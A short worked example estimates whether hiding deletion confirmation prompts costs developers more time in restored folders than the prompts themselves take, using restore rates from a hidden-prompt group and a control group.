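Suppose that after three months people have restored 0.6% of the folders in the hidden group and 0.5% in the other. Over 54,000 hidden prompts, that is 54 extra restored folders, or 27 hours of work. The true difference could be zero, or as high as about 0.29 percentage points, or 78 hours. At ten seconds each, the hidden prompts would have taken developers 150 hours, so hiding them saves the company time even at the higher figure.
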